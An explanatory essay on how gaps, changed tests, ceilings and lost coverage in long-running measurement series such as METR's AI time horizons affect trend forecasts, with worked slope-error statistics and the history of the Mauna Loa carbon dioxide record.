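# Why unbroken long-running measurement series matter for forecasting AI capability trends

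## What a measurement series is and how it can break

Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) extend a trend. Someone tests models from several years in the same way, fits a line through the results and reads off where the line will be in two or five years. Keeping the line up to date requires running the same test on each new generation of models, and somebody has to pay for that.

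An evaluator with uncertain funding can run last year's test on this year's models, which adds a data point to the series. Or it can interrupt the series and spend the money on a new test for a question that has just come up, such as whether models can now find security holes in working software. The right choice depends on how much the gap would harm forecasts and how long the old test will stay worth running.

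### The basic terms

A measurement series consists of repeated measurements of one quantity by a method that stays stable enough for early and late values to be comparable. The carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii are a familiar long-running example. According to the Climate Data Guide's *Climate Data Records*, a committee of the US National Research Council defined a climate data record as a time series "of sufficient length, consistency and continuity to determine climate variability and change". These three requirements are separate. Thirty years of readings from two thermometers that nobody ever compared are long and continuous, but not consistent.

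A one-off evaluation is a test built for a particular model, risk or question, with no commitment to repeat it. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at one developer at one time. If METR repeated this every autumn, the 2026 assessment would become the first point of a series.

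In its vocabulary for statisticians, SDMX (2009), an initiative for exchanging official statistics, defines a benchmark as a recognised standard that serves as a basis for comparison. In AI the word usually means a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is a collection of real programming problems from open-source software projects, each with an automatic check of the answer. A benchmark produces a measurement series only if somebody keeps running it on new models under the same conditions.

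A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release. OpenAI's GPT-2 was one in 2019, but a series that tracks frontier models has long since switched to newer ones.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. The research group Epoch AI collects such figures for many models. Unlike benchmark scores, these figures don't measure what a model can do.

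The 50% time horizon needs more explanation. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which a model has a predicted one-in-two chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

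$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives $\beta$, which sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$, the horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero, and since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the chance of success is 50%.

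METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation publishes its results, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

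### From a straight line to a doubling time

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles again and again in the same length of time. If it starts at $H_0$ and its doubling time is $D$, then after a time $t$ it has reached

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

On an ordinary chart this is a curve that hugs the bottom and then shoots up, and it is hard to judge by eye whether such a curve has sped up. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

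$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{D}$$

which is a straight line with slope $1/D$. That is why people draw exponential growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples: one minute, ten minutes and a hundred minutes sit at even intervals. Steady exponential growth looks straight, and a change of pace looks like a bend.

The doubling time is $D = \ln 2 / \beta$, where $\beta$ is the slope using natural logarithms (a different $\beta$ from the one in the success curve). Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date and found a doubling every 207 days, which is a slope of about 0.0033 a day, or growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. The two ends of their data provide a rough check. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and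 twelve doublings, in a little over six years. The horizon therefore doubled about every 190 days, somewhat faster than in the regression because o3 sits above the fitted line.

For a forecast, the slope matters more than the level. Suppose someone wants to know when the horizon will grow from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. That takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each. If the true starting horizon is half the measured one, the date slips by one doubling time, 207 days, and it would slip by the same amount if the target were a working year. But if the true doubling time is 120 days, the wait is a little over two years, and the error grows with every further doubling.

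Fortunately, the slope is also the better measured of the two, as long as the method stays the same. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in their slope than in any one model's horizon. If a suite has too many tasks that are easy for AI given their length, it lengthens every model's horizon similarly, which raises the trend line but leaves its slope roughly unchanged. The errors cancel in the slope only because all the models are tested on the same tasks.

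Even when a trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, successive doublings may not be equal advances. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. Keeping a method constant makes the readings comparable with one another but doesn't provide such a unit.

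### Four kinds of break

A break, a standard term in official statistics, is a point in a series where the measurements before and after are no longer comparable. Breaks are common in long-running series. The Glossary of Meteorology's *length of record* entry describes uniform weather records of even 50 years as rare, because observers change their hours or practices, stations change their sites or instruments, and cities sometimes grow up around the stations. AI series are far younger, and they break in four main ways.

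The simplest break is a gap, a period in which nobody takes any measurements. Unlike a missed temperature reading, a missed AI reading can sometimes be recovered, because an evaluator can test last year's model this year as long as the developer still offers it. Kwa and colleagues wanted early data points for their trend line, but OpenAI no longer offered the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They instead tested the closest available substitutes, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. Evaluators can probably fill a gap of a few months, but for a gap of several years they may have to use similar substitutes or leave it empty.

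A series also breaks when the evaluator changes the test or the procedure. The mildest change shifts all new readings by a constant amount, called an offset (on a logarithmic scale, this means a constant factor in the original units). The line jumps at the changeover but keeps its slope, and anyone who knows the offset can subtract it. Changes that affect strong and weak models differently are more awkward because they alter the slope. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on its modelling assumptions. It had corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a statistical fit that discourages extreme values. Without any new task runs, the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the recent stretch of the line became a little flatter.

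Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its time-horizon suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, so only forecasts based on the recent trend needed revising.

The third kind of break is a ceiling, which evaluators also call saturation, where models solve nearly all of a test and their scores no longer distinguish them. A ceiling is easier to miss than a gap because the evaluator may keep running the test on schedule. On a benchmark scored in percentages, many models end up just under 100. To estimate a time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, the evaluator needs enough long tasks that the model fails. When failures are few, the estimate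 depends heavily on how the evaluator chooses to fit the curve. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. In May it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

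The last kind of break is lost coverage, where measurements continue but for fewer models or from less information. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its results page as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The missing models probably aren't a random sample, so leaving them out could bias the trend as well as make it less precise. METR prioritizes evaluations that inform its work on the risks of autonomous AI, and it also tests some models out of curiosity. A trend for frontier models is especially vulnerable, because leaving out one record-setting model can make progress seem to stall and then jump.

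Coverage can also shrink when developers stop disclosing data. A record of training compute depends on someone knowing how each developer trained each model. Even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to share what it learns. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, but an outsider comparing them with a similar assessment a year later would have little of the underlying evidence.

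### Which breaks a lack of money causes

Lack of money causes gaps most directly, because an evaluator that can't pay its staff or computing bills stops measuring. It also leaves some models untested. METR says it skips some releases because of "limited capacity". A single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks and involves about a thousand separate runs, with human review of the suspicious ones.

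Funding shortfalls are less closely linked to breaks caused by changed tests. A shortfall can push an evaluator towards a cheaper procedure, such as running each task fewer times or guessing how long humans take instead of timing them. But one of METR's two changes was a correction and the other an enlargement, and METR would presumably have made both sooner with more money. A well-funded evaluator can also break a series by improving the test without running the old version alongside the new one.

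A series hits a ceiling because models improve, and no budget prevents that. Money does pay for the harder tasks that replace the old ones. People have to make timed attempts at these tasks, and Kwa and colleagues already used 2,529 hours of human attempts for a suite whose longest tasks took about 30 hours. A lack of money therefore prolongs a ceiling. The evaluator's budget matters least when a series breaks because of non-disclosure, since the developer decides what to disclose.

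### The two positions in outline

A change of pace is a difference between two slopes, so detecting one takes several comparable readings from both before and after the change. Somebody has to take the early readings before anyone knows that they will matter. When Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up, one of its benchmarks, WeirdML V2, had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That gave it little statistical power to detect a break in the trend. When money is short, this is a reason to favour continuing the old test over building a new one. An evaluator can usually build a new test next year, but may never recover a missed reading once the developer has withdrawn the model. Good measures are also scarce. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes AI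 forecasting as "often hamstrung" by the lack of a good vertical axis for plotting performance over time, and welcomes the time horizon as a common unit for very different tasks. On this view, letting such a measure lapse means losing something that took years to get.

The argument for changing tests is that a fixed one soon measures the wrong thing. Models reach its maximum score, its questions leak into training data, and developers tune their models to do well on it. The risks and uses that people care about also change, and a test from three years ago may not cover them. An evaluator who keeps running such a test gets a consistent record of something that is no longer useful, and spends money that could have gone to a current question. Some critics think that the best-known series already has this fault. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR's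 horizon measures performance on benchmarks, and that extrapolating it greatly overstates the length of the research tasks that AI can handle inside AI companies. If he is right, a longer and smoother series would only make people more confident in a mistaken forecast.

One can accept most of both arguments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, calls for ongoing monitoring that can detect discontinuities and for a steady supply of new assessments, on the grounds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. An evaluator with enough money can do both. One that can afford only a single test has to judge how badly each kind of break would damage the trend, and how much of that damage could be repaired later by linking the old test to a new one.

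## What a gap or a changed test costs a trend estimate

An evaluator can calculate in advance how much a break in a series will affect a trend estimate. A six-month gap in the middle of a two-year series adds little error to the estimated slope of a straight line. If the evaluator resumes with a new test whose scores can't be compared with the old one's, the error triples.

### The error of a fitted slope

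Suppose an evaluator takes $n$ readings, and each one equals a straight line plus an error:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the reading at time $t_i$, $a$ is the height of the line at time zero, $b$ is the true slope, and $e_i$ is the amount by which the reading misses the line. The usual way to fit a line, least squares, picks the one with the smallest sum of squared misses. Its slope is

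$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)\,y_i}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average date of the readings. Putting the first equation into the second makes $a$ drop out, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

$$\hat b = b + \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)\,e_i}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

The fitted slope is therefore the true slope plus a weighted sum of the errors. If the errors are independent of one another and all have standard deviation $\sigma$, the top of the fraction has variance $\sigma^2\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2$. Dividing by the square of the bottom and taking the root gives the standard error of the slope:

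$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

The uncertainty in the trend estimate therefore depends only on how widely the readings scatter around the line ($\sigma$) and how far they spread out in time (the sum). A reading near the average date adds almost nothing to the sum, while a reading at either end adds a lot.

In this example, there are 24 monthly measurements of the 50% time horizon, in logarithms to base 2, so one unit is one doubling. The true slope is 0.25 doublings a month, a doubling time of four months, which is close to the 131 days that METR estimated for the period since 2023. The scatter is 0.5 doublings, so a typical reading is off by a factor of about 1.4. The average of months 1 to 24 is 12.5 and the squared deviations sum to 1,150, so the standard error of the slope is $0.5/\sqrt{1150}$, or 0.0147 doublings a month. A 95% interval around the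 true slope runs from 0.221 to 0.279, or doubling times of 3.6 to 4.5 months.

### Missing readings

If funding runs out for months 10 to 15, the evaluator loses a quarter of the readings, but the slope error grows by less than 1%. The squared deviations of those six months add up to only 17.5, which leaves a total of 1,132.5 and a slope error of 0.0149.

The result depends on where the gap falls. If the last six months are missing instead, the sum drops to 484.5 and the error rises to 0.0227, about 50% higher. An evaluator who stops early has this larger error until measurements resume.

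An even sparser series, with three readings in the first three months and three in the last three, gives a slope error of 0.0194. This is smaller than the error from 18 consecutive readings from the start, because readings at both ends of the period make the slope estimate much more precise. The result holds only if the trend was straight during the 18 months without readings.

### Lost comparability

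Suppose the gap still covers months 10 to 15, but the evaluator returns with a different test that shifts all later readings by an unknown constant. The fit now needs a separate height for each side of the gap, with one slope for both. Only the rise within each side's nine months helps estimate that slope. The squared deviations of nine consecutive months from their average sum to 60, so the two sides together give 120. The slope error is $0.5/\sqrt{120}$, or 0.0456.

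The other 1,012.5 of the original 1,132.5, or 89% of the information about the slope, came from comparing the average level before the gap with the average level after it, 15 months later. That comparison requires knowing the offset.

The evaluator can buy some of it back with anchors, which are models measured under both tests. If each anchor gets one reading per test, each with error $\sigma$, the difference between its two readings has variance $2\sigma^2$. Averaging over $k$ anchors estimates the offset with variance $2\sigma^2/k$. The slope error then follows from

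$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(120 + \frac{15^2}{2/9 + 2/k}\right)$$

where $2/9$ comes from the averages of the two nine-month stretches. Five anchors bring the slope error down to 0.0228, half of what it was without any. Twenty bring it to 0.0175. Even an unlimited supply could do no better than 0.0149, the error of the gap alone, so the first few anchors are worth the most. How well real AI tests link up is an empirical matter that this arithmetic can't settle.

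| Monthly readings over two years | Slope error, doublings a month | 95% range around a doubling time of 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete series | 0.0147 | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| Six middle months missing | 0.0149 | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| Last six months missing | 0.0227 | 3.4 to 4.9 |
| Middle gap, then a new test, 20 anchors | 0.0175 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| Middle gap, then a new test, 5 anchors | 0.0228 | 3.4 to 4.9 |
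| Middle gap, then a new test, no anchors | 0.0456 | 2.9 to 6.2 |

The difference is larger in a forecast. Extending the fitted line two years past the last reading gives a 95% range of about a factor of two in either direction, with or without the gap. The unknown offset widens that range to a factor of nearly six.

Readings from the new test also add little to the trend estimate unless the evaluator knows the offset between the two tests. With only the nine months before the gap, the slope error is 0.0645. Three months of readings on the new test reduce it to 0.0254 if the offset is known, but only to 0.0635 if it is not. *Predicting trend errors in the presence of data gaps* (Richardson, Lebsock and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in trends fitted to simulated satellite records. Trend errors usually shrink as a record gets longer, but they no longer shrink as expected when the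 offset across the gap is too uncertain. Fitting the offset as a free parameter keeps its size from distorting the trend, but the error becomes much larger and the new satellite's data do almost nothing to reduce it.

There are other remedies besides anchors. *Magnitudes and Timescales of Total Solar Irradiance Variability* (2016), a paper on the Sun's energy output, describes two ways to measure a long-term trend. One is to measure continually with instruments that drift by less than the trend. The other is to wait until the trend exceeds the absolute accuracy of the different instruments, which doesn't require continuous measurements.

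Time horizons have some claim to absolute accuracy because they are measured in human working time, which means something outside the test. If two independently built suites gave horizons for the same model that typically agreed to within about 25%, the evaluator would know the offset between the suites as well as if it had been estimated from five anchors. It isn't obvious that they would, since METR had no valid timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate of how long those take, as Nguyen and Fithian note in their recalculation of the horizons.

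### An offset without a gap

A series can lose comparability even if no month is missing. Suppose the evaluator switches tests after month 12 and has no anchors to link the two. In each half, the months' squared deviations from their average sum to 143, for a total of 286, compared with 1,150 for the unbroken series. So the slope's variance roughly quadruples, and its standard error roughly doubles, to 0.0296.

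The factor of four is general. For evenly spaced readings, the sum of squared deviations grows with the cube of the length of the series. Cutting the series in half leaves two pieces with an eighth of the original sum each, or a quarter together. If the switch comes after a fraction $\tau$ of the series, the share that survives is

$$\tau^3 + (1-\tau)^3 = 1 - 3\tau(1-\tau)$$

which is smallest in the middle. A switch a quarter of the way through leaves 44%, and one near either end leaves nearly everything. The formula also shows why the gap did so much more harm in combination with the new test. A gap of six months costs less than 1% in precision by itself, but once the two sides are no longer comparable, it shortens each of them from twelve months to nine and raises the error by half, from 0.0296 to 0.0456.

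Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived the same factor for environmental records such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation, where stations replace instruments or move. They wanted to know how many years of monthly data it takes to detect a trend. By detection they meant that the estimated slope is more than twice its standard error, and they asked for a 90% chance of that happening. Their approximation is

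$$n^* = \left[\frac{3.3\,\sigma_N}{|\omega_0|}\sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}}\,\right]^{2/3}$$

where $n^*$ is the number of years, $\omega_0$ is the trend per year, $\sigma_N$ is the scatter of the monthly readings, and $\phi$ is the correlation between one month's error and the next. An unknown shift multiplies the years by $1/[1-3\tau(1-\tau)]^{1/3}$. At the midpoint this is the cube root of four, or 1.59. For a trend of 1% a year in ultraviolet radiation, with values of scatter and correlation typical of American stations, they calculated 11.9 years without a shift, 15.7 with one a quarter of the way through, and 18.9 with one in the middle.

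The same formula gives much shorter times for AI trends because they are so steep. With the numbers from the worked example, eight months of readings are enough to establish that time horizons are growing. But that growth is not in doubt, and forecasters need to know how fast it is. Telling a doubling time of four months from one of five takes about two years of monthly readings, or just over three if there is an unknown offset at the midpoint. Decisions that depend on the answer may have to be made well before then.

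Overlooking an offset is worse than admitting that its size is unknown. Suppose the new test in the worked example makes every horizon appear twice as long as the old test would. If the evaluator fits one line through both halves, the estimated slope is 0.313 and the doubling time is 3.2 months. That slope is off by about four standard errors, so the usual confidence interval would exclude the true value. The bias shrinks as the series gets longer, so an estimate of the long-run trend can remain usable despite a mistake that would ruin an estimate of the recent pace. Over six years, the same overlooked offset at the midpoint would inflate the slope by about 8%, compared with 25% over two years.

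Weatherhead and colleagues found a large effect in ultraviolet readings from Albuquerque. The readings seemed to fall by 0.85% a year, with a standard error of 0.21. When they allowed for a sudden drop in September 1986, the trend became a rise of 0.10% a year with a standard error of 0.32, which is statistically indistinguishable from no trend.

### Real jumps and changes of pace

Nobody knew what had caused the drop at Albuquerque. It could have been a change in an instrument or in the radiation itself. A statistical fit can't distinguish the two, because it represents an instrument offset and a real jump in the same way, as a step on a certain date. If both happen at once, the readings determine only their sum.

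This could easily happen in AI. Suppose that an evaluator introduces a new test in the same month that a developer releases a model with double the expected time horizon. Treating the step as an offset erases a real advance. Treating it as progress may create one that never happened. More readings on the new test won't separate the two, however many there are. Running old models on the new test will, because those models have not improved since their release and any change in their results must come from the test. (This assumes that the developer still offers them unchanged.)

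A change of pace is harder to detect than a trend. If the pace changes exactly halfway through the 24 months, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error of 0.059 doublings a month, four times that of a single slope through the complete series. An acceleration from 0.20 to 0.30 doublings a month, which shortens the doubling time from five months to a little over three, would be only 1.7 standard errors, so many such accelerations would go unnoticed.

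An unknown offset at the moment the pace changes doesn't make this comparison worse, because the evaluator measures each slope within its own half and a constant shift affects neither. Gaps and changed tests do make it harder to date the change in pace. Suppose the pace doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 at an unknown time. In a complete series, the evaluator can extend the line from each side and see where they meet, which dates the change with a standard error of about 1.6 months. If the six middle months are missing, the standard error grows to about 2.9 months, and a 95% interval is wider than the gap. If the test also changed during the gap, the readings can't date the change in pace within it, because for every date there is an offset that makes the lines meet there. The 2026 gap in time-horizon data makes any acceleration that began during it similarly hard to date.

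Uncertainty about when a trend changed also makes the new pace less certain. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' research taste, expresses their performance as a compute multiplier. This multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until a break in December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. The 95% interval for the recent doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date of the break held fixed, and widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date was allowed to vary.

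*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for detecting accelerations, using artificial benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles. The method, which also has to estimate when the break occurred, reported the change within two to three months under moderate noise, provided that all models sped up. But on data without any acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The paper recommends using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On real scores, it found a break in April 2024, after which the measured pace was 1.95 times as fast, just below the paper's threshold of two. With that many false alarms, I would put little weight on such a result alone.

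### A test that stretches the scale

So far the new test has only shifted the readings. On the logarithmic scale, a new reading $y'$ might relate to the old one by

$$y' = d + c\,y$$

where $d$ is the shift and $c$ is the stretch. If $c$ is 1, the new line runs parallel to the old one. If $c$ is 1.25, every slope measured on the new test is a quarter too steep. A steady doubling time of four months turns into 3.2 months from the day of the switch, and the chart shows an acceleration that never took place.

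Fitting a step at the changeover removes a shift but not a stretch, and collecting more data doesn't fix a stretch either. The bias from an overlooked shift fades as the series grows, but a stretch distorts every later month by the same proportion, so more readings only make the false acceleration look more certain.

A stretch is also harder to estimate from anchors than a shift. To estimate a shift, the evaluator averages the differences between the anchors' results on the two tests, and the anchors can be at any capability level. A stretch shows up only in how those differences change from weak models to strong ones. Five anchors spaced one doubling apart determine $c$ to within roughly 0.22, which makes the slope uncertain by 0.056 doublings a month. That is more uncertainty than a pure shift causes with no anchors at all. Spacing the five anchors three doublings apart cuts the uncertainty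 in $c$ to about 0.07. Rerunning only the latest few models is nearly the worst way to estimate a stretch. If the old test has reached its ceiling, no anchor can cover the range above it, which is where forecasts start.

Satellite operators face a similar problem when the difference between two instruments drifts over time. Weatherhead, Harder and colleagues (2017), in *How long do satellites need to overlap?*, calculated how long two solar instruments needed to overlap. About five months were enough to determine a constant offset to within 1%, but determining a relative drift to within 0.1% a year took two and a half years. When the quantity being measured rises steadily, a stretch in one test's scale looks just like a drift, because the gap between the two tests widens every month.

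We should expect stretching in time horizons because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. A small gain in ability raises a model's horizon a lot where difficulty is flat across task lengths, and very little where difficulty climbs steeply. The two statisticians see no reason to expect new, longer tasks to preserve the roughly straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time in the present suite. If they don't, adding them would change the pace of the measured trend even if the models kept improving as before.

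Stretching an entire series by the same factor is harmless for some purposes. In the statistical model of Ho and colleagues, multiplying all capabilities by a constant, with matching changes elsewhere in the model, fits the scores equally well, so they set the scale by fixing the values of one benchmark. This choice changes the units of every slope but not the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one. Stretching only part of the series is harmful because it changes the slopes in that part relative to the rest.

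### Straight lines and independent errors

All these figures assume that the true trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The finding that a gap does little harm to the estimate depends on this assumption more than on anything else. If the pace changed twice during the missing months, a line drawn across them would show the average pace but neither change.

They also assume that the errors are independent, but errors tend to persist. A model family that happens to suit the tasks will probably suit them again at its next release, so several consecutive readings may lie above the line. Weatherhead and colleagues showed in 1998 that a correlation of 0.5 between successive months multiplies the slope error by about 1.7. In the worked example, that would raise 0.0147 to about 0.026. The same correlation would increase the time needed to detect a trend of 5% a decade, with a monthly scatter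 of 10%, from 16.3 years to 23.4. Correlations that last for many years are a bigger problem. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) describes such records as having long valleys and mountains. A stretch that starts in a valley and ends on a mountain is hard to distinguish from a small real trend.

Repeating a measurement doesn't necessarily help either. METR runs each model on each task several times. If all runs were independent given the fitted chances of success, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. The repeated runs therefore carry much less information than the same number of independent runs would, and treating each run as independent makes the error bars too narrow.

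Analysts can correct for some of this, but not for a slow drift in the measuring method. In *Stability Specifications for Climate Data Records*, Merchant, Woolliams and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 versions of a 40-year sea temperature record with a known trend, natural variability and slowly changing instrument errors. The standard formula estimated the error in the slope at only 45% of its true size. Adding the El Niño cycle to the fit removed a bias in the trend but lowered that estimate to 27%, because the fit now left smaller residuals. A correction designed for correlated errors raised it to 64%. It could not recover the rest because the part of the drift that resembles a trend goes into the slope and leaves no trace in the residuals. Detecting that part requires checking the instrument against something that hasn't changed, which for an AI test means retesting old models.

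## What happened when other sciences interrupted their records

Lack of money, accidents and politics have interrupted measurement series in many other sciences, most of them far older than any in AI. Some of those series recovered almost completely, but in at least one, researchers still disagree about the trend more than thirty years later. Much of the difference arises because an unknown offset between the measurements before and after a gap makes a fitted trend much more uncertain than the gap alone, which has little effect. We have to look at past cases to learn how often people manage to recover that offset.

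### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Scientists had measured carbon dioxide in the air since the nineteenth century but could not tell whether it was rising. *Money for Keeling* (2024), the American Institute of Physics's history of how the Mauna Loa programme was funded, describes a network of 15 stations that Scandinavian institutions set up after a 1954 conference. The stations' readings swung widely from place to place and from day to day. Values published at the time ran from under 200 parts per million (ppm) near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator, and most researchers thought the air itself varied this much.

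Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist in California, suspected the methods instead. In *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, his account from the 1970s, he recalls sampling the air in forests, on beaches and on mountains, and finding close to 315 ppm almost everywhere around midday. He froze the carbon dioxide out of each sample with liquid nitrogen and measured it in a manometer, which gives the amount of a gas from its pressure in a known volume. The method was accurate but took more than an hour per sample.

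Keeling needed a faster instrument to keep a continuous record, so he chose an infrared analyser designed for factories, which compares how much light a sample and a reference gas absorb. No suitable reference gases existed, so his laboratory had to prepare its own and measure them on the manometer. This chain of comparisons allowed the series to continue through changes of equipment, because a new analyser that measures the same reference gases reports on the same scale as the old one. When Keeling's group later found that the analysers had a systematic error, it could correct the old readings as well as the new ones.

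The Mauna Loa analyser began measuring carbon dioxide in March 1958. The concentration rose until May, power failures stopped the equipment for several weeks, and in July the reading was below March's. Keeling worried that the numbers would be "hopelessly erratic". He recognised a seasonal cycle only over the following winter. Plants take up carbon dioxide in the northern summer and return it in winter. The second year's record repeated the first almost exactly.

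Roger Revelle, who had hired Keeling at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, had expected only a baseline that someone could check 10 or 20 years later. Two surveys are an efficient way to measure a steady rise, but CO2 at Mauna Loa also swings by about 6 ppm with the seasons, and its early growth was about 0.7 ppm a year. A survey in May followed by another in September ten years later would have shown a rise of about 1 ppm instead of 7. Researchers needed a continuous record of the seasonal cycle before they could plan sparse measurements sensibly.

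Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* gives another reason to prefer continuous measurement. If scientists had measured carbon dioxide only every decade or two, critics could reasonably have asked whether the later readings were consistent with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. The full record also allows a stricter test of the explanation that fossil fuels caused the rise. Scripps calculated the curve that would result if 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air. This curve matches the record at both ends, which proves little because Scripps chose the percentage to make it match. But it also bends upwards between those ends as the record does, which two isolated surveys could not have shown.

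### The gap of 1964

In the early 1960s Congress cut the budgets of the science agencies. The Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research that didn't directly serve forecasting, and the staff at Mauna Loa heard that the observatory would probably close. The carbon dioxide programme there needed roughly $100,000 a year. Keeling shut down the continuous analyser at the South Pole at the end of 1963, partly because of its cost, and the Mauna Loa record has a gap of about three months in early 1964.

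Accounts of the cause differ. Keeling blames disruptions under the threat of closure, and a review quoted in CO2.Earth's *1958 background CO2 and the Keeling Curve* also attributes the gap to underfunding. According to AIP, the instrument broke down that spring despite the staff's long hours, and Keeling used the breakdown to argue for money for a full-time technician. These explanations are compatible, since a programme without a technician will take longer to repair a broken analyser.

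The three-month gap in 1964 barely affected the estimated trend. Carbon dioxide rose by only about 0.2 ppm in that time, Keeling already knew the seasonal pattern from earlier years, and the reference gases put the readings before and after the gap on the same scale. Losing those months adds about 0.3% to the error of a straight line fitted to the record from 1958 to 1976. The Scripps page describes the measurements as continuing "without interruption" since the late 1950s, although it also mentions the 1964 shutdown.

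A permanent closure would have been much worse. Keeling thought the Scandinavian programme would have produced considerably better data within a year or two, because its new head had adopted an infrared analyser and begun using aircraft to check ground readings. But the programme had no money for a remote station, and he thought data as good as Mauna Loa's might have taken many more years. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the AIP history supports it. By 1962, four years of Mauna Loa readings had already settled an important question about how much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the air. Older data had suggested that all of it was, but the Mauna Loa record implied that only about half was.

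Keeling also extended the series back before the observatory's first reading. From 1957 he had tested analysers at the Scripps pier in La Jolla, where air from Los Angeles often contaminated the samples, so he used only the lowest reading of each week. The pier and Mauna Loa records overlapped for about two years from April 1958, with a few more readings in 1962. The pier values were on average 0.42 ppm lower than those at Mauna Loa, while he had expected a difference of 0.20 ppm based on aircraft and ship measurements. He used the overlap to convert the 1957 pier readings into Mauna Loa equivalents, and did the same with his manometer samples from 1955 and 1956.

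Keeling trusted the converted 1957 readings more than the converted earlier samples. The 1957 readings came from the same pier as the readings that overlapped with Mauna Loa's, and he had selected them by the same rule. The earlier samples came from other places and had no overlap with Mauna Loa's record. He thought they might be too high by as much as 1 ppm, which is more than a year's growth. An overlap gives a reliable offset only for readings taken in the same way as the overlapping ones.

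### Sixty years of short-term money

The programme's funding remained uncertain after 1964. A presidential advisory panel recommended in 1965 that monitoring continue for at least several decades, but this secured only minimal funding for the next few years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) existed to fund new discoveries, and its officials told Keeling that they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. They once asked him to separate the routine work from the basic research so that another agency could pay for the routine part, but he didn't reply. According to the Scripps page, one funding condition required two new discoveries a year from the records.

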